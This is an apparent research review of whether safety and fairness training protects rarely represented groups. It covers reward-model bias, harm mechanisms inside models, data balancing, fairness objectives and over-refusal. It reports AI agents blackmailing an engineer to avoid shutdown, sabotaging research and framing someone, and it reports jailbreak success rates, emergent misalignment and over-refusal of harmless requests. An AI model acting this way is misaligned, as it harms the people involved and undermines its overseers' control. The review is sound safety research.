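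Pretraining might therefore explain some of the low scores for minority groups. The Gemma-based and Llama-based models with "blacks" and "homosexuals" near the bottom were trained on the same preference data, but their lowest-scoring words differ considerably, so that data can't be the whole explanation. If a dataset contains at most one pair about Taoists, the reward model has to rely on what its base model associated with Taoists and on what it learned from pairs about other people. But the experiments didn't measure attitudes to groups, and their pairs covered every subject, so they don't show how many pairs about one group would be enough.

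### How a reward model's bias reaches the chat model

A low score for a group's name does no harm in training if it affects every reply equally. Reinforcement learning typically compares several replies to the same prompt, so if they all mention Taoists, the penalty cancels out. The penalty matters when some replies name the group and others avoid naming it. For instance, a penalty on the word "Dalit" could teach a chat model to leave the word out of a biography, as Gemini and Claude did in the caste audit.

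A reward model can also favour different replies depending on whom the prompt mentions. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, using pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a person is Black or white, or female or male, where the difference shouldn't affect the answer. A recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, gave the same reply a higher score when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man.

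The researchers then used this reward model to train a small Qwen model. They had first trained it on 10,000 conversations that never mention people, so that it would start with as little bias as possible. Reinforcement learning made its replies more helpful but also made them differ more between groups. The reward model gave high scores to somewhat different replies for each group, and the chat model learned to produce them. Four modified training methods slowed the growth of this bias without preventing it.

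*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) describes a related test in which researchers add a statement such as "I am a woman" to a reply before the reward model scores it. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) gives examples of reward models that reversed their choice between two replies when the text was in African American Language instead of mainstream English.

These experiments involve some of the field's most studied groups. Demir and colleagues tested only two races and two genders, so their results don't show whether a reward model treats prompts about rare groups more or less consistently than prompts about common ones.

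### Whether better reward models are fairer

Developers usually choose a reward model by its score on a general benchmark, which would help rare groups if the best models were also the fairest. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* that the best models are the fairest. They tested eight reward models from RewardBench, a public leaderboard. All eight gave some groups significantly higher average scores than others. The two highest-ranked models had the smallest gaps, at 12% and 10% of their average score, while the gaps for the other six ranged from 40% to 263%.

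But the "groups" in this benchmark are eight academic fields, such as physics and economics, each represented by 2,000 research abstracts. A model that scores economics abstracts lower than physics abstracts may still treat ethnic and religious groups equally.

The percentages are also hard to interpret, because the zero point of a reward score is arbitrary. Suppose a model's average score is 2 and the gap between two fields is 1, or 50% of the average. Adding 8 to every score doesn't change how the model ranks replies, but it cuts the gap to 10%. The top-ranked model was the second least fair of the eight by a different statistic, which compares the differences between fields with the variation within them.

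Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 models for stereotypes, using StereoSet among other datasets. Skywork-8B, one of the five they studied in depth, chose the stereotype over its opposite in 64% of pairs about gender, 58% about professions, 43% about race and 40% about religion. These preferences cancel out in the average, so the model looks almost perfectly neutral overall, choosing the stereotype in about 51% of pairs.

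Most of the other models also favoured stereotypes about gender and occupation. Of the 16 models built specifically as reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes, 12 significantly preferred occupational ones, and none significantly preferred the opposite in either category. On race, seven preferred the stereotype and seven preferred its opposite.

Higher-ranked reward models avoided stereotypes about race and religion more often, but did no better on gender. That advantage disappeared among models built on the same base-model family, so the base model may matter more than the quality of the reward model. The results for religion are less certain because StereoSet has few items about it.

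Rarity doesn't explain this pattern well. Gender must be one of the most common subjects in both pretraining text and research on bias, yet the models did worst on it. Their training text may have contained more gender stereotypes, or developers may have included more training examples about race and religion.

Some models seem to avoid stereotypes crudely, by preferring irrelevant sentences to stereotypical ones. InternLM2-7B had the strongest preference for anti-stereotypes of the five models, but it also ranked an irrelevant sentence above a relevant, stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. With an explicit instruction to continue the text, it mostly chose the relevant sentence and slightly favoured stereotypes over anti-stereotypes.

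The same study compared safe and unsafe replies across five types of risk. Four of the five models did worst on discrimination, where they ranked the safe reply higher in 76% to 86% of pairs, compared with 90% to 96% for dangerous information. A reward model that makes more mistakes about discrimination than about other risks would have to generalise unusually well to protect groups missing from its data.

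### A shared mechanism for harmful text

Chat models are harder to interpret than reward models because they have no single score to inspect. But researchers can disable part of a model and see which abilities it loses. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this with three models from 2024 in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They estimated which parameters contribute most to writing harmful replies and set those to zero, except the ones that ordinary tasks also need.

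Researchers removed only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. The models then produced far less harmful text, even when the researchers prevented them from refusing. They kept most of their other abilities, but followed instructions somewhat less well and refused harmless questions about money more often.

The most relevant result for rare topics is that the effect carried over between types of harm. The researchers compared hate speech, malware, physical harm, adult content and privacy violations. Removing parameters they had identified from malware requests also greatly reduced hate speech and instructions for hurting people. To make the test fair, they excluded requests that belonged to both the type used to find the parameters and the type used for testing. The sets of parameters for different harms overlapped substantially with each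 other, but barely with the set for answering trivia questions.

Writing harmful text and refusing to write it are separate abilities, though. Without those parameters, the models could still recognise a harmful request and explain the danger. The experiment shows that models rely partly on the same parameters to write different kinds of harmful text, so safety training could affect many kinds at once by changing those parameters. It doesn't show that models have one rule for refusing every kind of harm.

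Safety training seems to affect how separate a model's harmful abilities are from its useful ones. In models without such training, the researchers couldn't reduce harmful output as much without also damaging useful abilities. They tracked this separation in OLMo 3, an open model from late 2025 whose developers published versions from each stage of training. Disabling refusals removed most of the separation in versions up to the end of supervised training, but much of it remained in versions from the DPO stage onward.

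This is some of the best evidence that preference training has effects beyond the examples it uses. The comparison isn't controlled, because later versions of OLMo 3 have also had more training of every kind. But ordinary instruction training wasn't enough by itself. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, showed no such separation once the researchers disabled its refusals.

Different subjects also share more than one mechanism. Orgad and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as dangerous medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Like harmful replies, emergent misalignment depended partly on a small set of parameters shared across subjects. But removing the parameters for harmful replies didn't prevent it, so the two have at least partly different causes.

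### What is left after removing general harm

A shared mechanism can coexist with separate ones. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect one type of harm each. When they deleted the pattern a probe relied on and trained a new probe, the new probe was still highly accurate. A model's information about one type of harm therefore isn't confined to a single pattern.

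In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) separated the general part of this information from the specific part. For each of 11 categories, they collected 100 pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless. One pair contrasts a request for a post calling an ethnic group subhuman with a request for a post celebrating the group's achievements.

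The difference between the model's average activity on the harmful and harmless requests is the category's harm vector, **v**. Pairs from all the categories together give a general harm vector, **g**. The category residual is what remains of **v** after subtracting the part that points in the same direction as **g**:

residual = **v** − (**v** · **u**)**u**, where **u** = **g**/|**g**|

In an invented example with two dimensions, general harm points along (1, 0) and the vector for hate speech is (4, 3). The general part of that vector is then (4, 0), and the residual is (0, 3). Real models have thousands of dimensions, and the researchers repeated the calculation at every layer.

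A residual could represent only the topic of the requests, such as computers or money. To test this, the researchers added each residual to a model's activations while the model processed a harmless instruction, then asked it whether the instruction could cause harm. They used Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, all from 2024.

| Category of harm | Effect of the residual on judgements of harm |
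|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence; adult content | Largest in all three models |
| Child abuse; physical harm; illegal activity; privacy violation | Smaller increase |
| Malware; economic harm; fraud; political campaigning; personal financial advice | Weak or close to zero |

The categories ranked in nearly the same order in all three models, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. So the models have a substantial signal of harm for hate speech besides the general one, while what remained for fraud or malware seems to be mostly the subject matter.

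Adding a residual could also make a model refuse harmless instructions, but this effect was less consistent across the three models, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.80. In Qwen, the hate speech residual raised judgements of harm by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals only 1.0% of the time. The illegal activity residual raised judgements of harm by only 5.1 points but caused refusals 7.1% of the time. Each model received only about 100 instructions, so these rates correspond to one and seven refusals. Even so, a model can evidently judge a request harmful without refusing it.

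The specific signals can also strengthen the general one. A residual contains none of the general harm signal at the layer where the researchers add it, but most residuals increased that signal in later layers, and by more than random changes of the same size did. A familiar type of harm may therefore trigger the general signal both directly and through its own residual. A type of harm that the model never learned to recognise would have only the direct route, which could weaken protection without removing it.

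### Preferences beneath refusals

Refusals can hide what a model would otherwise say about a group. In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from 2023 and 2024 to choose which of ten groups best fits a description, for example, which nationality is most likely to produce a healthcare scammer. The 4,800 questions cover 16 attributes, including race, religion and body type, with equal numbers of flattering, unflattering and neutral descriptions.

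The models usually declined to choose. Llama 2 7B gave a valid answer to about 20% of the questions, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did so for about 13%. When the researchers weakened the internal signal that accompanies refusal, these rates rose to 100% and 94%.

The models chose some groups far more often than others. With ten options, an impartial model would choose each group about 10% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B chose Americans as the strongest job candidates about 91% of the time, and Black people as the prisoners most likely to reoffend about 56% of the time. The larger Qwen model chose overweight people for most of the unflattering descriptions. Neither newer nor larger models were consistently fairer.

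Forcing a model to choose probably exaggerates some of these preferences. A model that leans very slightly towards one group could name it every time, and it can't answer that nationality is irrelevant. The researchers also ran BBQ, the multiple-choice bias test, with and without their intervention to check whether it creates bias. Bias scores hardly changed, but the refusal rate fell only from 73% to 69%, so the intervention had little opportunity to distort the answers.

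Still, the results suggest that safety training often teaches a model to withhold a prejudiced answer without removing the prejudice. If a question about Taoists or a small caste doesn't trigger a refusal, the model's answer will reflect its underlying preference. Something similar may have happened with OpenAI's models without any intervention. GPT-5 refused far less often than GPT-4o to complete sentences about caste, and it mostly completed them with stereotypes.

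For very rare groups, a missing refusal could matter more for requested abuse than for unprompted bias. A model that has read very little about Taoists may have no strong stereotype to reveal when it has to choose among religions. But it doesn't need a stereotype to write an abusive news report about them, because the user supplies the accusation.

### From types of harm to target groups

The internal evidence fits a mixture of a general rule and separate associations. A shared component could let protection spread between groups, which is consistent with the transfer to Native Americans when DPO training left out examples about them. Protection could still have many gaps, because other components are specific and the link between recognising harm and refusing is uneven.

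But this evidence mostly compares common types of harm that developers' policies usually name. Orgad and colleagues and Park and colleagues both treat hate speech as a single category and don't report separate results for abuse of different groups. A model could therefore use the same internal mechanisms for malware and hate speech and still respond weakly to hatred of Taoists.

Park and colleagues' method could test this with few changes. Researchers would calculate a harm vector for each target group instead of each category, using matched hostile and friendly requests about the group, and compare it with a vector for abuse of people in general. Because both requests in a pair name the group, the effect of the name would largely cancel out.

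The first part to examine would be the general signal, which the residual leaves out. Suppose the vector for abuse of Jewish people is (4, 3) and the vector for abuse of Taoists is (2, 0), with general abuse again pointing along (1, 0). The Taoist vector has no residual, so the model has learned nothing specific to Taoists. Its general signal is also only half as strong, which might be too weak to trigger a refusal. The model would then be failing to recognise the abuse, even though it uses the same general signal for both groups.

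Such a test would have to keep the requests that models fail to refuse. Park and colleagues used only pairs in which the model refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one. This selection makes sense for studying how refusal works, but in a test of rare groups it could discard the cases where protection fails.

The comparison could start with some less-discussed groups already in public tests. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) lists the groups in one such test, BBQ, which include Roma people and people with cerebral palsy. Outsiders could run the comparison on open models, and the leading laboratories could run it on their own models. It would take much less compute than removing a group from the safety data and retraining.

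## Training on principles, balanced data and group weights

Developers have at least three ways to protect groups and topics that rarely appear in safety data. They can teach a model why abuse is wrong, in the hope that it will apply the same reasoning to groups missing from its training examples. They can also add the missing examples, or change the training objective so that errors on rare groups count for more. None of the studies below compares these methods on the same rare groups, and much of the evidence comes from related problems.

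### Teaching principles and reasons

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses written principles to produce preference data. A language model reads a prompt, two replies and a principle, and picks the reply that fits the principle better. A reward model then learns from these choices. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how general the principles can be. They trained one reward model using principles about five traits, such as a stated desire for power, and another using nine principles that all amount to doing what is best for humanity.

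The general reward model was trained on about 98,000 questions about AI traits, with no labels for ordinary harms such as toxic language. On a test of ordinary harms, its largest version still picked the less harmful reply more often than a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. But the principle worked less well on questions only loosely related to it. On questions about whether an AI insists on having its own identity, the reward model picked the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

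A principle about humanity doesn't single out any group, so in theory it covers Taoists as well as anyone else. But the labelling model interprets the principle in each case, and Kundu and colleagues expect that interpretation to depend on the model's pretraining text. They say it is unclear whether the method reduces discrimination or perpetuates it. If the labelling model can't identify why an accusation against Taoists is harmful, it will give the reward model a wrong label, even if the principle is good.

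A gap in Anthropic's own safety data led to a more recent test. In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude 4 models acting as agents in fictional scenarios sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to gaps in the safety data, which was nearly all chats and included no examples of agents using tools. They suggest that when safety training doesn't cover a situation well enough, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about badly behaved AIs.

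The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three test scenarios after further training on different kinds of data. The scenarios involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training data | Size | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, with replies that also discuss ethics and values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
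| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right action helped much less than training on examples that also gave reasons. The advice data worked as well as a dataset 28 times larger, even though in its examples the user faces the dilemma and the AI takes no action. When the researchers skipped the last step in producing this data, in which Claude rewrites each reply to fit its constitution, the misconduct rate was 19%. The rewriting may have improved the replies in other ways too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons.

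The model trained on the advice data also had the best overall score for misconduct in an automated assessment that went beyond the three scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included scenarios like the test, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model for which Anthropic used the newer methods.

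Teaching a model a principle before showing it examples can also change what it learns from them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences. One copy's documents said the preferred cheeses were affordable, and the other's said they were American. Both copies then trained on the same chats about cheese, which fit either explanation. The first came to prefer affordable items in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

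The method also reduced misconduct by agents. Training on documents about a written specification, then on example conversations, lowered the misconduct rate from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training on conversations with written-out reasoning, without the documents, lowered the rates only to 48% and 14%. With enough of these conversations, however, the second model did about as well without the documents.

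Li and colleagues also compared two ways of expanding a set of five rules, keeping the two specifications the same length. One explained the values behind each rule, and the other split each rule into many subrules. Both reduced misconduct. One Qwen model had twisted a safety rule to justify harm in 20% of cases. Explanations cut that share to 2%, while subrules cut it to 12%.

### Principles without examples

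To protect a rare group, a model may have to apply a principle that it has read but never seen applied to that group. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using an invented charter for assigning crews to trading ships. The models read documents about all seven of the charter's rules, then trained on examples of only five. They followed those five almost perfectly. GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy that hadn't read the documents. For Gemma 3 27B, the rates were 37% and 26%.

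Some of this gain came from worked examples in the documents. The gain shrank in both models when the researchers replaced the examples of the two missing rules with general descriptions.

The charter is probably a harder test than group abuse. Its rules are arbitrary, so knowing that a crew must hold the right specialty doesn't help a model infer how many runs a crew may do in a week. A rule against demeaning people already applies to Taoists, so the model only has to recognise the case. Coded insults are more like the charter, because each one is a separate fact.

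Contradictory examples can undo what a model learned from documents. In another experiment, GLM was trained on documents about the charter and then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew gave the same answer. When the two later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter reduced this to 13%, although the model still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before. Safety data can contain similar contradictions, such as the harmful preferred replies that Chehbouni and colleagues found, so a model could learn a principle from documents and an exception to it from examples.

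Researchers disagree about whether the benefit survives later training. Kutasov and colleagues found that it persisted through reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. Baines and colleagues found that one kind of reinforcement learning nearly erased it, and they cite an OpenAI study from March 2026 in which it mostly disappeared when models learned to reason. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once and expect leading laboratories to have better methods.

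The 2026 experiments all test agents' misconduct or invented tasks rather than abuse of groups, so it is a plausible inference, not a tested result, that teaching reasons would protect Taoists. A direct test would train one model on refusals alone and another on refusals that explain why demeaning people is wrong, leave the same groups out of both training sets, and compare the transfer ratios.

### Filling the gaps

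Adding examples doesn't depend on the model drawing the right general lesson. The simplest version is to change how often training uses the examples a developer already has. *HoloAegis* (2026) reports that BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, has about 79,500 examples on violence, 27,100 on hate speech or offensive language, 2,000 on self-harm and 1,700 on child abuse. If the developer samples at random, training uses about 40 violence examples for each one on self-harm. If the developer instead uses 10,000 from each category, repeating examples in the small ones, the categories have equal influence. But each self-harm example then appears five times, which adds no new wording or situations.

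Balancing by type of harm can make protection worse for rare groups. Randomly cutting hate speech from 27,100 examples to 10,000 removes 63% of them, so a group with only three examples has about a 25% chance (0.63³) of losing all three. To avoid this, the developer would have to balance by target group within the hate speech category.

In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used category balancing to train a moderation model for the Chinese company Ant Group. They started with 1,918,565 examples, kept 1,121,574 after checking the labels, and sampled 811,897 of those to balance both the safety labels and nine types of risk.

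| Safety label | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 450,000 | 55.4% |
| Unsafe | 317,134 | 39.1% |
| Borderline | 44,763 | 5.5% |

The sampling was meant to stop common risks from dominating while keeping rare ones, such as politically sensitive content and a catch-all called "Others". Prejudice and discrimination was one of the common types, so any cuts would probably have removed some examples about target groups. The finished model averaged 0.878 on F1, which counts both missed harms and false alarms, compared with 0.858 for a larger model from Alibaba. But all seven training variants that Liu and colleagues compared included the balancing, so we can't tell from the experiment whether it helped.

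Sampling can't help a topic that has no examples, but a language model can write examples from a list of harms. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes a moderation model trained this way. Its designers wrote 46 policies, 29 about harms and 17 about harmless subjects, and divided them into 2,940 subcategories. A language model then produced about 1.26 million training records in 46 languages, an average of about 430 per subcategory. It paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic and in similar words. For arson, the harmless request might ask how investigators detect an accelerant.

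Similar coverage for target groups looks feasible. Covering 1,000 groups, with 20 kinds of abusive request in each of 46 languages, would take 920,000 examples. Checking them would be harder than producing them, because few people can judge whether a Hausa insult aimed at a small ethnic group is realistic.

### What happens to a category that nobody listed

A topic missing from the list gets no synthetic examples, and category balancing doesn't increase its share. If the dataset has a catch-all category, the topic shares it with all the other unlisted topics. The gap is also hard to notice, because developers often use the same list to report results. *HaloGuard 1.0* acknowledges that its coverage is limited by how detailed its list is.

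Every list of harm categories also reflects someone's choices. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a moderation model trained on data balanced across harm categories, and it presents its list as one deployment policy rather than a general definition of harm. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that existing datasets each cover only some risks and categorize them inconsistently. They also found that training one model on every category can make the categories interfere with each other, so adding a missing category may weaken the model on others.

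A long list of rules might even lead a model to neglect hazards the list omits. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, gave models detailed safety rules covering 12 categories of hazard. One type of jailbreak (a disguised harmful request) worked on Llama 3 8B 44% of the time without the rules and 78% of the time with them in the prompt. The researchers think the model concentrated on the listed hazards and neglected others. But when they replaced the rules with a short principle and a few example cases, the jailbreak still worked 72% of the time, so the length of the list can explain only a small part of the increase.

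*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a moderation model that has 28 built-in categories and lets operators define new ones in its instructions, without retraining. Operators can therefore fix a gap quickly once somebody notices it, provided the model knows enough about the new category to recognise it. Until then, protection has to transfer from other examples, as it did for Native Americans when Brito and colleagues left them out of DPO training.

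### Making the worst-protected group count

Ordinary training can neglect a rare group even when the data includes it. If *L*(*g*) is the average loss on group *g*, *n*(*g*) is its number of examples and *n* is the total, ordinary training minimises

average loss = sum over groups of (*n*(*g*)/*n*) × *L*(*g*)

Worst-group training minimises the largest of the group losses instead:

worst-group loss = max over groups of *L*(*g*)

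In an invented example, a common group has 990 examples and a rare group has 10. Training could turn the starting model into either model A or model B.

| Model | Loss, common group | Loss, rare group | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.501 | 0.60 |
| A | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.408 | 1.20 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.480 | 0.48 |

Ordinary training selects A because its average loss is lower, even though A doubles the rare group's loss. If the loss is −log *p*, as in supervised training, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the target output, a typical *p* for the rare group falls from about 55% to 30%. Worst-group training selects B, which improves both groups but helps the common group less than A does. In practice, worst-group training gives more weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss.

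This objective has no effect on a group missing from the data, because the group has no loss to include. Ten examples may not be enough either. A large model can memorise them and bring their loss close to zero, and the objective then stops giving the group extra weight, even if the model still handles new requests about the group badly. A single wrong label among the ten would also strongly influence training.

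### Fairness constraints on the reward model

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, limit the differences between groups instead of minimising the worst loss. Their method, FARO, starts with the probability that a reward model gives to the reply people preferred. If *q*(*i*) is the average of this probability for group *i*, *q*(1) is the average for a reference group and γ(*i*) is the largest difference that the developer allows, training minimises roughly

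preference loss + sum over groups of λ(*i*) × max(0, |*q*(1) − *q*(*i*)| − γ(*i*))

Training raises the penalty λ(*i*) while the difference between groups is too large. This version is called demographic parity. A second version, equalised odds, compares the groups separately for pairs that the reward model ranks correctly and pairs it ranks incorrectly. A third version, counterfactual fairness, compares people who share another characteristic that may legitimately affect the answer, such as age.

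A constraint that requires equal average probabilities across groups can be met by lowering the higher one. For example, if the reward model averages 90% for one group and 60% for another, lowering the first to 60% would satisfy the constraint. Only the preference loss discourages this. Worst-group training, by contrast, gains nothing from making the better group worse.

Choi and colleagues prove a limit on how unfair the trained reward model can be on new data. Part of the limit shrinks with more computation. The rest is proportional to √(log(1/δ)/*n*), where *n* is now the size of the smallest group and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. If δ is 5% and the unspecified constant is 1, this part is about 2 percentage points when the smallest group has 10,000 examples, 17 points when it has 100 and 55 points when it has 10. With a single example it exceeds 100 points, so the limit guarantees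 nothing for the groups that most need it.

By another theorem, a chat model trained with FARO's reward model should be at least as fair, up to a small error, as one trained with an ordinary reward model. The theorem doesn't guarantee that either chat model will be fair. A separate bound limits the chat model's unfairness to that of the starting model plus √(2 × KL divergence between the two models). Once the KL divergence reaches 0.5, the added term is 1, the largest possible difference between two probabilities, so the bound no longer limits unfairness. The divergence in the summarisation experiment by Song and colleagues was far larger.

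The researchers tested FARO on three small models from 2024. They trained reward models on PRISM, a preference dataset with demographic labels, and used them to choose answers on BBQ, the multiple-choice bias test. The table shows results for questions that give too little information to single anyone out. For each model, it shows the version of FARO that reduced bias most.

| Model | Bias score, original | Bias score, FARO | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, FARO |
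|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9 | 9.0 | 42.1% | 45.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 11.4 | 8.0 | 59.0% | 58.9% |

Bias fell without much loss of accuracy. But the baselines were the original chat models, so some of the improvement may come from training on PRISM rather than from the fairness constraint. Comparing FARO with an ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs would separate the two effects. The reward models also chose the answers directly, so the results don't show whether fairness carries over to a chat model through reinforcement learning.

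In a second test, the reward models picked one of ten generated replies to prompts that mention various identities. The least toxic version of FARO cut Gemma's average toxicity by about 81%, but Phi-3's by only 7.5% and Qwen's by 9%.

Worst-group training and FARO both need a group label on each example. For rare groups, the labels may have to describe the people a prompt targets, whereas PRISM's labels describe the people who gave the preferences. A language model could add the labels, but it would have to recognise that a rare name refers to a group. Merging small groups into one, such as "minor religions", would provide enough examples for a reliable average, but that average could hide a high loss for Taoists if losses for the other groups were low.

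### Whether stronger protection means more over-refusal

A common objection to all these methods is that a model trained to protect more groups will also refuse more harmless messages about them. Some models already refuse harmless messages about certain groups more often than others.

Good evidence supports the objection when training rewards refusal alone. Jin and colleagues trained two models on 500 harmful requests, each answered with the same short refusal. One type of jailbreak then succeeded 51% of the time against Deepthought-8B, a small reasoning model, compared with 79% after training on refusals that reasoned about example cases. But both models became considerably less helpful on harmless requests. Similarly, when Kundu and colleagues left helpfulness data out of the general reward model's training, the chat model became evasive.

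Other training methods avoided the trade-off. The table compares three of them, which taught the models to reason about cases. The last column is the share of harmless prompts that the model answered on XSTest, a test of over-refusal.

| Model | Training | Jailbreak success | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 44.4% | 88.0% |
| | Supervised examples | 30.5% | 85.2% |
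| | DPO | 37.8% | 88.8% |
| | Reinforcement learning | 20.4% | 89.1% |
| Deepthought-8B | None | 84.0% | 88.8% |
| | Supervised examples | 78.6% | 86.6% |
| | DPO | 81.1% | 90.8% |
| | Reinforcement learning | 76.2% | 91.2% |

Reinforcement learning gave the best protection without reducing the share of harmless prompts answered. The apparent gains on harmless prompts were only about three and six prompts out of XSTest's 250, so they may be due to chance. The reward favoured refusals that gave reasons over refusals that didn't, and a penalty kept each model close to its starting point. Either the reward or the penalty could explain why over-refusal didn't rise.

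Paired data can also keep false alarms low. The smaller HaloGuard model wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless requests and missed 9.5% of harmful ones, averaged over seven tests. None of these results is broken down by target group.

Worst-group training could increase over-refusal for a rare group. If the training data has only ten examples about the group and all are abusive, giving them more weight may strengthen the link between the group's name and refusal. Making harmless messages about the group a separate group in the objective would counter this, because refusing them would then produce a high loss. Covering 1,000 groups with 100 abusive and 100 harmless examples each would require 200,000 labelled examples, about a sixth as many as HaloGuard's designers generated.
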